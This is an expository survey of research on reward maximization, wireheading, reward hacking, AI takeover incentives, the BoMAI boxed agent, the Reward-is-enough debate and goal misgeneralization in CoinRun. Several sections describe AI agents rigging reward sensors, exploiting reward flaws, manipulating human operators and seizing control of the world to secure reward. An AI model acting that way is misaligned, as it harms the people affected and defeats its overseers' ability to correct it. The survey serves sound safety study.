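Muehlhauser and Hibbard were unusually open about reasoning from AIXI to future machines. They called the approach exploratory engineering, Eric Drexler's term for studying devices that nobody can build yet. Earlier examples include scientists working out the basics of spaceflight before Sputnik and Turing describing the limits of computers before anyone built one. They acknowledged that some experts saw no route to human-level AI through approximations of AIXI, but AIXI was the first general model precise enough to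 support formal arguments. They added that "AIXI-like agents model a critical property of future AI systems", the need to explore and learn models of the world.

That property concerns what an agent knows, but wireheading depends on what the agent does with its knowledge. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent also learns a model of the world, yet it mostly avoids using the delusion box. The comparison with spaceflight has a similar weakness, because every rocket obeys the laws of physics but only some agents choose their actions by expected reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard did state this condition when they said that the problems affect whole families of agents and gave reward maximizers as their example.

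Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought these ideas to many more readers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered controlling an AI by rewarding it for good behaviour, but warned that it might not trust people to keep rewarding it and might consider it less risky to seize the reward mechanism. He suggested refining the method with "cryptographic reward tokens", secret number sequences that the AI values for their own sake and cannot obtain by wireheading. The first token would provide 99 percent of the utility the AI could ever have, and the second 99 percent of the remainder, so a long campaign to capture the supply would gain it very little. If rebelling always carried at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token, and cooperating carried less than a 1 percent risk, then "a utility-maximizing AI would always cooperate".

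This is also a deduction about an ideal agent, and Bostrom assumed that designers could build the desire for tokens into it. Designers who tried to instil that desire by training would first have to find out whether the training had worked.

In 2016, Hutter and Tom Everitt modeled wireheading as a function $d_s$ that stands between the reward a person intends and the reward the agent observes. In state $s$, the intended reward is $u(s)$, but the agent observes $d_s(u(s))$. Suppose an untidy office deserves 0.2, a clean one deserves 0.9, and a rigged sensor always shows 1. A reward maximizer prefers an untidy office with a rigged sensor to a clean office with a working one. Everitt and Hutter's alternative agent uses observed reward as evidence about $u$, and a constraint based on its beliefs removes the incentive to rig the sensor. The designers don't have to list every action that counts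 as wireheading.

Everitt and Hutter (2018) noted that critics often call reinforcement learning "inherently unsafe and misaligned", partly because of wireheading and delusion boxes. The paper sorts the sources of misalignment into types and describes ways to remove each one. Its analysis concerns Bayesian agents, which update explicit beliefs about the world as AIXI does, and does not establish which of these problems a trained network would have.

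### Reward hacking in ordinary machine learning

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues turned to systems that engineers were already building. They thought talk of superintelligence often led to needless speculation. They used "reward hacking" to mean finding solutions that score well in some literal sense but defeat the designer's intent, and described it as a generalization of wireheading.

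"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses a robot that cleans an office as its main example. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If its designers notice that good cleaning usually goes with heavy use of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour bleach down the drain.

Amodei and colleagues listed six sources of reward hacking, including imperfect sensors, software bugs, and measures that stop tracking success once a system optimizes them. Only one of the six is wireheading as Ring and Orseau understood it. Something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and an agent that can reach it could tamper with it. Amodei and colleagues were particularly concerned about cases where a human provides the reward, because the agent might then have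 an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) reported that some trained agents were already taking advantage of software bugs, for example by winning video games through glitches. Also in 2016, an agent in a boat race learned to circle one spot and collect points without finishing. These cases are good evidence that training on a flawed reward can produce behaviour that exploits the flaw.

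Cases of agents exploiting flaws in their reward functions are weak evidence about what the agents want. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a machine learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function and "would like to find any way it can of exploiting problems" in it. But one of their own examples shows that exploitation can occur without any such desire. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the designs that score best, was set to design a circuit that keeps time. It instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The loophole was found by the search process and not by the circuit, which had no representation of its score.

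"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) described the delusion box as an environment in which "standard RL agents distort their own perception to appear to receive high reward", but Ring and Orseau's agent was an idealized planner modelled on AIXI. The paper's proposed experiment, with more realistic versions of the box, could have tested whether ordinary trained agents behave that way.

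The two pictures sometimes predict the same behaviour. Amodei and colleagues expected that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". AIXI would keep using such a hack because it has the highest expected reward. A policy-gradient network may also keep using it, because each rewarded use makes the next one more likely.

The broad definition suited engineers, since many of the proposed remedies don't depend on the agent's motive. One was to cap the maximum reward, and another was to plant vulnerabilities as tripwires that reveal when an agent exploits them. But the definition gave the same name to a robot that pours away bleach and one that rewires its own sensor. Researchers later separated the two, calling the first specification gaming and the second reward tampering.

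### Removing the incentive

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter made the most detailed argument of the period in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Developers who use reinforcement learning need the intended task to earn more reward than anything else the agent could do. The task no longer does so once the agent can take over the world, neutralize everyone who might interfere, and give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. Cohen et al. call reward hijacking "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

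Whether a reward maximizer attempts a takeover can depend on how capable it is. Suppose an agent has a million steps left and earns 0.5 per step by doing its job, for a total of 500,000. A successful takeover would bring 1 per step, or nearly a million in total, and a failed one would bring nothing. The takeover has the higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above about 50 percent, so below that the agent works honestly. As the agent becomes more capable, the chance rises, and at some point the agent attempts the takeover, although its goal has not changed. Years of good behaviour from a weak reward maximizer would therefore be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

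Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), for which this calculation comes out differently. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can act only by displaying short texts on a screen, and the operator types in replies and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

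BoMAI maximizes only the reward of the current episode. It can influence the outside world only through an operator who leaves the room, and by then it has already received all of that episode's reward. In a 100-step episode with an expected reward of 0.5 per step, persuading the operator to leave after step 40 would lose it 30 in expected reward and gain it nothing. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious" because power outside the room is of no use to it.

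Cohen and colleagues themselves pointed out a gap in this reasoning. The computer stores the rewards in memory, which somebody could alter later. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and if nobody has ever tampered with the computer, two hypotheses fit its experience equally well. Its reward could be the number the operator types or the number in memory. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI could benefit from tricking the operator into having the memory changed after leaving the room.

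To favour the first hypothesis, they penalized each model of the world for the memory it uses during an episode. A model with $\ell$ cells of memory gets a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that needs 20 extra cells gets about a millionth of the weight. A model of the room alone should need less memory than one that also tracks events outside while the episode is running.

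From this they proved that the probability that BoMAI eventually relies only on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. They also proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less and less often over time.

Both results assume that the true environment is among BoMAI's hypotheses. BoMAI would therefore have to be able to simulate the entire world, so nobody could run it. The safety proof also assumes that accurate models with harmful incentives need more memory. In support, Cohen and colleagues reported that memory use rose with the size of the environment among better-than-median agents on a public leaderboard. This is modest evidence, because the assumption is about models of the whole world. They also expected BoMAI to have an incentive to give convincing answers, which might not be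 correct.

Their theorems cover only BoMAI, but they also wrote that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to intervene in the provision of its reward, and that "this follows straightforwardly from the directive to maximize reward". The inference is sound for an agent that follows such a directive, as AIXI does. The same claim appears in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, and Cohen and Hutter returned to the subject with Michael Osborne in 2022.

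In places, though, Cohen and colleagues wrote about reinforcement learning in general. They said that, by default, "an RL agent has an incentive to gain arbitrary power in the world". This is true if "incentive" means only that power would increase the agent's reward, but it predicts the agent's behavior only if the agent acts on that incentive. Cohen and colleagues worked with ideal agents because they thought future AI was such a vague concept that, without a well-defined algorithm to stand in for it, "all design and analysis would be hand-waving". They hoped that practical systems could later adopt BoMAI's safety features.

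### Dissent

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI, objected to how far people were stretching these arguments. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book and of writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Goertzel granted that the case for existential risk had some logical foundation. But he complained that in informal discussion, people often turned arguments that a disaster was possible into claims that it was likely. He also wrote that the dangers of reward-maximizing AI "are taken as problems with AI in general". He preferred a theory in which intelligence develops by self-organization, in close contact with a changing environment.

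Goertzel was right that the deductions cover only some possible minds. But he treated reinforcement learning and reward maximization as the same paradigm, so his objection gives little reassurance about systems that a company trains on reward.

In an essay on whether wireheading is common among animals and artificial minds, Brian Tomasik tentatively suggested that it may not be. The simplest organisms act on reflexes, such as withdrawing a limb from heat. A creature that works this way doesn't estimate future reward, so the reward it could get by tampering wouldn't influence its actions.

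Drexler, whose term Muehlhauser and Hibbard had borrowed, directly questioned the premise about training. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that studies of advanced AI relied too heavily on the model of a single rational agent pursuing its own goals. He expected general capabilities to come from many AI services, each performing bounded tasks, including developing better AI.

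Drexler argued that in reinforcement learning, the training system is usually distinct from the agent it produces. Rewards guide the training, and the resulting agent need not value them. Ring and Orseau's deduction still holds for the planner they defined. Under Drexler's distinction, a trained network could still choose its actions in the same way as that planner, but anyone applying the deduction to a network first has to show that it does.

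## The claim that reward is enough, 2021 to 2026

Drexler treated reward as a tool that developers use during training. But two years later, in *Reward is enough* (2021), DeepMind researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Silver had worked on both MC-AIXI and DQN, and Sutton had co-written the standard reinforcement learning textbook.

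AI researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as labeling images for vision and parsing sentences or predicting words for language. Silver and colleagues argued that maximizing a single reward could require all of these abilities at once if the environment was complex enough.

Their proposal is easy to confuse with Sutton's older reward hypothesis. Sutton suggested that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Silver and colleagues point out in a footnote that their hypothesis is about the abilities an agent needs to pursue any one of those goals, while Sutton's is about which goals a reward can express.

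### One reward, many abilities

The first example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel that acts to minimize its hunger. To do this well, it has to recognize good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember the places. It also needs some social intelligence to protect its store by bluffing other squirrels about where the nuts are.

The second example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps through occasional human inspection. The robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they are. Understanding conversation would help it predict future mess, and persuading young children to make less mess would help even more.

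Silver and colleagues then go through a list of abilities and explain why an agent would need each one to collect reward.

| Ability | Why reward would call for it |
|---|---|
| Innate knowledge | A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything |
| Learning | An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and no brain can hold everything that every possible life requires |
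| Perception | The cost of mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming |
| Social intelligence | An agent that can anticipate and influence others usually gets more reward |
| Language | Understanding a warning prevents harm, and negotiating can bring in food |
| Generalisation | A fruit-eating animal may find a new tree every day, and may have to cope with injury or drought |
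| Imitation | A baby can copy its mother's choice of food |
| General intelligence | One long life includes foraging, fighting and fleeing, all in the service of the same overall reward |

"Reward is enough" takes its best evidence from an actual system from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these together from the final result and discovered new opening sequences.

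Silver and colleagues also think the choice of reward may matter little. Suppose an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It might start by learning to recognize pebbles and find beaches, then study the tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and set up a pebble-collecting corporation. They present this as encouraging. The example closely resembles a well-known warning about a superintelligent AI that turns the whole world into paperclips because making them is its only goal, but they don't discuss that risk.

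The argument is weakest where it moves from abilities that would help an agent to abilities it must have. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, pointed out that the kitchen robot could maximize cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. This would take some intelligence, since the robot would need perception and planning, but it would not need to remember where the cups go or talk to children. The abilities an agent needs depend on the easiest way to get the reward. In three of the Atari games that Bellemare and colleagues tested, the easiest way was to do nothing, and an agent with access to a delusion box needs only enough skill to operate the box. Silver and colleagues' argument therefore requires that rich environments offer few such shortcuts. They give examples of environments that demand skill, but no general reason to expect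 shortcuts to be rare.

### Maximizing reward and learning to maximize it

The hypothesis applies to any agent that maximizes reward well, however it works internally. Silver and colleagues define an agent as a system that selects actions given its history of observations and actions. Unlike AIXI, their agent has limited memory and must act in real time.

"Reward is enough" makes a separate conjecture about how to build an agent that maximizes reward. It conjectures that the most general and scalable way is to have the agent learn by trial and error, and that powerful agents which learn this way in complex environments will in practice become generally intelligent. It argues that an agent that can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward must eventually acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly demands.

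The "if" in that argument matters because most short training runs in the earlier button example never found the action with the highest reward. An engineer can't infer from a fact about the best possible policy what a particular training run will produce. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this. They don't guarantee how much experience learning would take, and they accept that someone could construct an environment in which learning fails.

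"Reward is enough" cites the AIXI tradition only briefly, mostly to contrast it with its own approach, and does not mention AIXI by name. It mentions Legg and Hutter's measure, which tests an agent in many environments, as one way to formalize general intelligence. It proposes instead that one reward in one sufficiently varied environment would be enough for general intelligence. It cites Hutter's 2005 book as an example of "universal decision-making frameworks", which it calls theoretical and incomputable, and describes reinforcement learning as the practical alternative. Its definition of intelligence comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world.

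The resemblance to AIXI is still strong. Hutter recast prediction, games and learning from examples as ways of collecting reward, and Silver and colleagues did the same for perception, language and social life. Hutter could prove theorems about an exactly defined agent, whereas Silver and colleagues pointed to AlphaZero, DQN and robots that had learned to grasp objects.

### Does the agent want the reward?

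The hypothesis in *Reward is enough* depends only on the claim that reward can produce intelligence, though many readers have taken the paper to claim also that the resulting agents will value reward. If training on hunger signals gave a squirrel an excellent memory and a love of nuts, hunger would have been enough to produce the memory, even if the squirrel never thought about hunger.

Some of the wording does suggest the second reading. Silver and colleagues refer to "the pursuit of reward" and state that the robot's "singular goal" is to maximize a signal. Taken literally, this describes a planner like AIXI. Alex Turner argues against assuming that trained agents are such planners in his 2022 essay.

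In other passages, however, Silver and colleagues repeatedly write that behaviour "may be understood as" maximizing reward, which is a claim about how well a description fits. They count directly adjusting a policy as a way to maximize reward, alongside predicting values and planning. By that standard, even the two-number softmax policy can count as a reward maximizer. They also note that an agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal as long as it serves that goal.

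The discussion of evolution in "Reward is enough" gives the clearest example of a reward that explains an agent's intelligence without being the agent's goal. The paper suggests treating reproductive success as the reward that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. It adds that an animal may learn during its lifetime from a different, internal signal that evolution has produced. Evolution can then favour reproduction while the animal seeks food, warmth and company. On this account, people are intelligent because of selection for reproductive success, even though many of them make no effort to maximize it.

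So *Reward is enough* is compatible with trained agents whether or not they want reward. Someone who believes its hypothesis has reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce capable agents, but needs a further argument to predict what those agents will want.

### Is there anything to test?

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He also thought it was circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and maximizing reward is the measure of success at achieving them, then explaining intelligence by reward maximization is explaining it in terms of itself. He compared this to the doctor in Molière's play who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

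The charge of circularity is partly right. It follows almost directly from those definitions that an agent good at maximizing reward in many situations is intelligent. But it could be false that minimizing hunger in a forest requires memory, or that trial and error could produce language from such a simple signal.

They are hard to test, though, because Silver and colleagues don't specify how rich an environment must be or how powerful a learner. MC-AIXI, for example, never learned to chase ghosts in Pacman. A defender can answer that the agent was too weak or had too little experience. The same answer is available after any failure, so no particular failure would count strongly against the conjecture. An agent that learned to talk from nothing but a hunger signal, however, would be strong evidence for it.

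Roitblat's other objection is about what designers provide before learning starts. AlphaZero was given the rules of its games, a list of possible moves, a method for searching the tree of moves, and itself as an opponent. It didn't have to discover that it was playing a game or work out which actions counted as moves. He argued that rewards can only select among existing alternatives, so a mouse in a cave will not learn to fly like a bat, even if flying would help it.

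A commenter replied that Roitblat was attacking a straw man, because nobody involved thinks brains start out blank. The reply is right about *Reward is enough*, which mentions the gazelle's innate knowledge and allows that evolution or a designer might supply it. But the reply also weakens the paper's claim, because if designers may supply any amount of structure, reward is enough only in combination with that structure. AlphaZero's performance doesn't show how much of its skill came from reward and how much from built-in structure.

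Glukhov raised a similar problem using human examples. He argued that the typical innovator can expect little or no financial reward, and that most criminals would earn more over a lifetime by legal work. Neither group seems to maximize its income. People's reward may not be money, and innovators may enjoy having a calling. But if a new reward can be added to the theory for any behaviour it fails to predict, no behaviour could show that the theory is wrong.

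### A task that no reward captures

Sutton's reward hypothesis has been easier to test, because mathematicians can check which goals a reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) did this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation, the action and sometimes the next situation. Precup and Singh were among the co-authors.

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who will maximize whatever reward she gives him. Alice can define her task by listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking sequences of situations and actions. They prove that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

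Their clearest example has two situations and two actions, and the acceptable policies use each action exactly once. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and leaves the lamp in each room either on or off. Alice wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't care which. She can choose four rewards: $k_1$ and $k_0$ for leaving the kitchen lamp on or off, and $h_1$ and $h_0$ for the hall lamp. Each round then earns the robot one of these totals:

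| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Yes | $k_1 + h_0$ |
| Off | On | Yes | $k_0 + h_1$ |
| On | On | No | $k_1 + h_1$ |
| Off | Off | No | $k_0 + h_0$ |

The two acceptable totals add up to $k_1 + k_0 + h_1 + h_0$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So whatever numbers Alice picks, the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. If she makes both acceptable policies optimal, the unacceptable ones will be optimal too. Discounting doesn't help, since it only multiplies each room's rewards by a fixed weight.

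Alice can solve the problem by letting the robot remember its last action and rewarding it for doing something different in the next room. This is the alternation environment that Legg and Hutter used in 2007. The difficulty arises because the description of the situation leaves out something the task depends on.

Tasks like this aren't rare in the small environments that Abel and colleagues sampled. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But they found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that there is none. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works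 in both, so Alice may need to know where Bob will be working.

Abel and colleagues assumed that Bob maximizes reward and set aside the question of how he learns. Their theorems therefore show what a designer can ask of a perfect maximizer, not whether training produces one. They suggested that future work on the reward-is-enough hypothesis examine whether reward can induce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition, not just behavior".

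### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives precise conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. It first appeared as a preprint, then at a conference two years after Silver and colleagues' paper. Bowling, Martin and colleagues start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences obey five rules.

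Four of the rules come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Given any two gambles, a person must prefer one or be indifferent between them. Preferences can't go in a circle. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, they must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate. And if the banana ranks between the apple and chocolate, there must be some odds at which a gamble between those two is exactly as good as the banana.

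With only these four rules, a reward already exists. It is the change in the value of the whole history each time a step is added to it. But whoever calculates it may have to remember everything that has ever happened. Bowling and colleagues added a fifth rule so that the most recent step would be enough. It gives the value $u$ of a history a simple form:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

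Here $t$ is the first step, $h$ is everything that follows, $r(t)$ is the reward for the first step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Putting the same first step before two possible futures can weaken the preference between them, or remove it if the discount is 0, but cannot reverse it. The lamp task breaks this rule because the robot should leave the hall lamp off after leaving the kitchen lamp on, and leave the hall lamp on after leaving the kitchen lamp off.

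Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis holds for goals that obey the rules, and only for those. Whether that settles anything depends on whether one thinks real goals obey them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. For example, a reward can't represent the goal of someone who has no preference between an increase in justice and an increase in mercy but doesn't find them equally good.

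Some goals with limits also can't be expressed as a total reward. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. A busy route earns 8 a day and uses 12 units, while a quiet one earns 5 and uses 10, so the company must choose the quiet route. Now suppose the taxi spends every other day in the garage, where it earns and uses nothing. The busy route then earns 4 a day on average and uses 6 units, while the quiet one earns 2.5 and uses 5. The company now prefers the busy route because it is within the limit and earns more. A total reward can't produce this switch, because the days in the garage add the same amount to both options.

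Bowling and colleagues discuss the same kind of case and hold that such constrained objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal. Yet people commonly want machines to stay within budgets and safety limits. The theorem doesn't establish whether to revise the company's wishes or the rules.

### Several rewards instead of one

Researchers who work on problems with several objectives also object that Silver and colleagues rely on a single number, although animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, and a self-driving car has to consider speed, safety and fuel. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

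Fixed weights are known to rule out some compromises that people prefer. If three routes score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and comfort, many passengers would choose the third, but no fixed weighting ranks it first. If speed has weight $w$ and comfort $1-w$, the third route always gets 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5. A designer can avoid this by computing a different number at the end of the trip, such as the lower of the two scores. That single number can reflect the passengers' preference, but the agent has to track both scores during the trip.

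*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, including those that no single reward can characterize, there is a Markov reward made of several numbers that does so. In the lamp task, one number could count the lamps left on and another the lamps left off, and a policy would be acceptable if neither count was zero.

Separate rewards also make it easier to change priorities. If the price of fuel doubles, a car that has learned from one combined reward may need retraining, whereas a car that has learned about time and fuel separately can switch to a policy it already has. Silver and colleagues could respond that an agent with enough experience would see the new price and adapt. This response works if the price was part of the agent's environment during learning, but not if the designers had built it into the reward.

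These objections weaken the reward hypothesis more than the reward-is-enough hypothesis. To produce intelligence, a reward has to make abilities useful, but it doesn't have to express every goal anyone might have. A reward for collecting pebbles expresses almost none. Silver and colleagues also let the environment, including its reward signal, depend on the whole history, so the lamp task is not a counterexample to their set-up. The objections do affect whether people could get the behaviour they want from such an agent. Some critics accept that a single reward might produce general intelligence but argue that relying on one would be dangerous.

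### From reward to experience

Slides for a 2025 lecture at McGill University, where Precup is a professor, present the same argument under the title *Reward is Enough*, then add, "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". The new wording shifts the emphasis from the reward signal to the agent's interaction with its environment, and treats reward as a flexible way to represent goals. The slides call the original paper a thought experiment. They also acknowledge that most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough", while the natural world is.

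*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, April 2025) gave the programme a new name and predicted that a new generation of agents "will acquire superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience". Silver and Sutton wrote the essay for a forthcoming MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*, according to Crouse's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (2025). Sutton, who had recently received the Turing Award, also presented the ideas at a conference in Edmonton (Amii, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, 2025).

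Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay responds to the success of language models. In 2021, Silver and colleagues had doubted that predicting text could produce language in its full richness, and had argued that imitating human data would limit a system to what people already know how to do. By 2025, Silver and Sutton acknowledged that training on human text, with some fine-tuning on human examples and preferences, had given language models "a sweeping level of generality". Many of the listed abilities had therefore been produced another way, which makes AlphaZero look less like the only model for general intelligence, although it doesn't refute the claim that reward is enough.

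Silver and Sutton now say the advantage of reward is that it lets agents go beyond human knowledge. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects this view to Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", in which he argued that general methods with a lot of computing power eventually beat methods that build in human insight.

Silver and Sutton also propose where the rewards should come from. As *Experience Is More Than Reward* describes their scheme, a high-level objective represents what people want, and a lower-level reward function selects and combines signals that the agent can measure in the world. A small amount of human guidance could then direct a large amount of independent learning. The same commentary criticizes Silver and Sutton for not explaining how this would work, for instance which signal should take priority when two conflict. The proposal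 partly addresses the objection of critics who wanted several rewards, since it starts with many signals and lets people influence the mixture, but the agent still learns from a combined reward.

Steven Byrnes, who works on making brain-like AI safe, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents that are less like today's language models than like MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and uses it to search ahead. But he strongly disagrees that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare.

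Developers usually deal with a bad reward by watching what the agent does, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this method to fail catastrophically at some point. The takeover argument of Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter is a reason to expect this with a true reward maximizer, because the developers might see nothing to correct until it was too late. Human guidance at the top level wouldn't solve this, because the agent would have an incentive to influence the people giving the guidance.

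In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language. Someone can ask a language model in English to look after a patient, but a reward function has to calculate a number from measurements, and the agent can exploit any gap between that number and the patient's welfare.

A commenter on Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton was more hopeful, suggesting that developers might be unable to build extremely capable agents without first solving most of the problem of agents that exploit their rewards. The commenter leaned towards this view because of the behaviour of two language models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but was ready to change their mind. Commercial pressure probably pushes companies to fix exploits that make a product useless, but it gives them much less reason to fix exploits that customers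 don't notice.

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the programme independently. *Era of Experience* (2026), an article from March, reports that he has founded a company called Ineffable Intelligence and that its first funding round raised about one billion dollars, which would be a record for a European startup. The money shows that investors take the capability claim seriously. If the company builds planners like MuZero, which Silver helped to create, the deductions about AIXI would need fewer extra assumptions to apply to its agents' goals. MuZero compares moves by the reward and value it predicts for them, which makes it closer to AIXI than a policy-gradient network is.

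## The case that trained agents do not pursue reward, 2019–2023

MuZero ranks its moves by predicted reward because its designers built it to. When designers supply only a network and a training procedure, nobody decides how the network will choose its actions, and any goals it has come from training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) developed a vocabulary for such goals two years before *Reward is enough*.

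"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) used a bottle cap to explain why a system's good results don't show that it has a goal. A cap keeps water in a bottle well because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. A network with a high score may be like the cap, or it may run a search of its own.

### Two optimizers, two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. AIXI is an optimizer because it searches through plans and represents reward. A training algorithm is one too, since it searches through settings of the weights, but an image classifier generally isn't. Training might, however, produce a network that plans. In that case there are two optimizers, the training algorithm (the base optimizer)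 and the network (the mesa-optimizer). If both work perfectly, they are related like this:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big)$$

Training picks the weights $\theta^*$ whose policy scores highest on the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected total reward. The network picks the policy that scores highest on its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training responds only to the resulting behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same behaviour.

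Suppose all the doors in a set of training mazes are red, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things will have identical scores in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, they will go to different places. An agent that pursued the reward signal itself would score just as well in training, so reward is one of many goals consistent with the training scores.

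Hubinger and colleagues also gave a reason to expect training to produce goals other than reward. Pursuing the base objective directly can take a lot of computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who wants to avoid pain can skip that calculation. Similarly, a robot whose goal is clean floors can spend its computation on cleaning without working out how clean floors lead to reward. This argument makes reward a less likely goal only where the link between task and reward is hard to work out. If a model has information that a grader will score its answer, it can work out the link with little computation.

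One of the co-authors, Vladimir Mikulik, restated the central idea for a wider audience in *Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019). He pointed out that a policy normally chooses each action without access to the reward, which only the training algorithm uses. He concluded that reward can't be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. That conclusion is too strong, since people save money for grandchildren they will never meet, and a network could pursue reward by relying on its own predictions of it. Mikulik's point still implies that such a network would be pursuing its own representation of reward, which could be wrong.

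Mikulik saw two ways to find out what a network pursues. Researchers can infer its goal from its behaviour in different situations or examine its internals. He was more enthusiastic about examining internals, but the first well-known experiment relied mostly on behaviour.

### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. They trained the networks with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method.

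During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, running to the right had earned as much reward as going for the coin, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

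An agent that ignores the coin can still bump into it, so the number of coins collected needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a version of the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference could come from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as their baseline, and their agents also missed the real coin less often than the invisible one.

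Small changes to training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the test levels.

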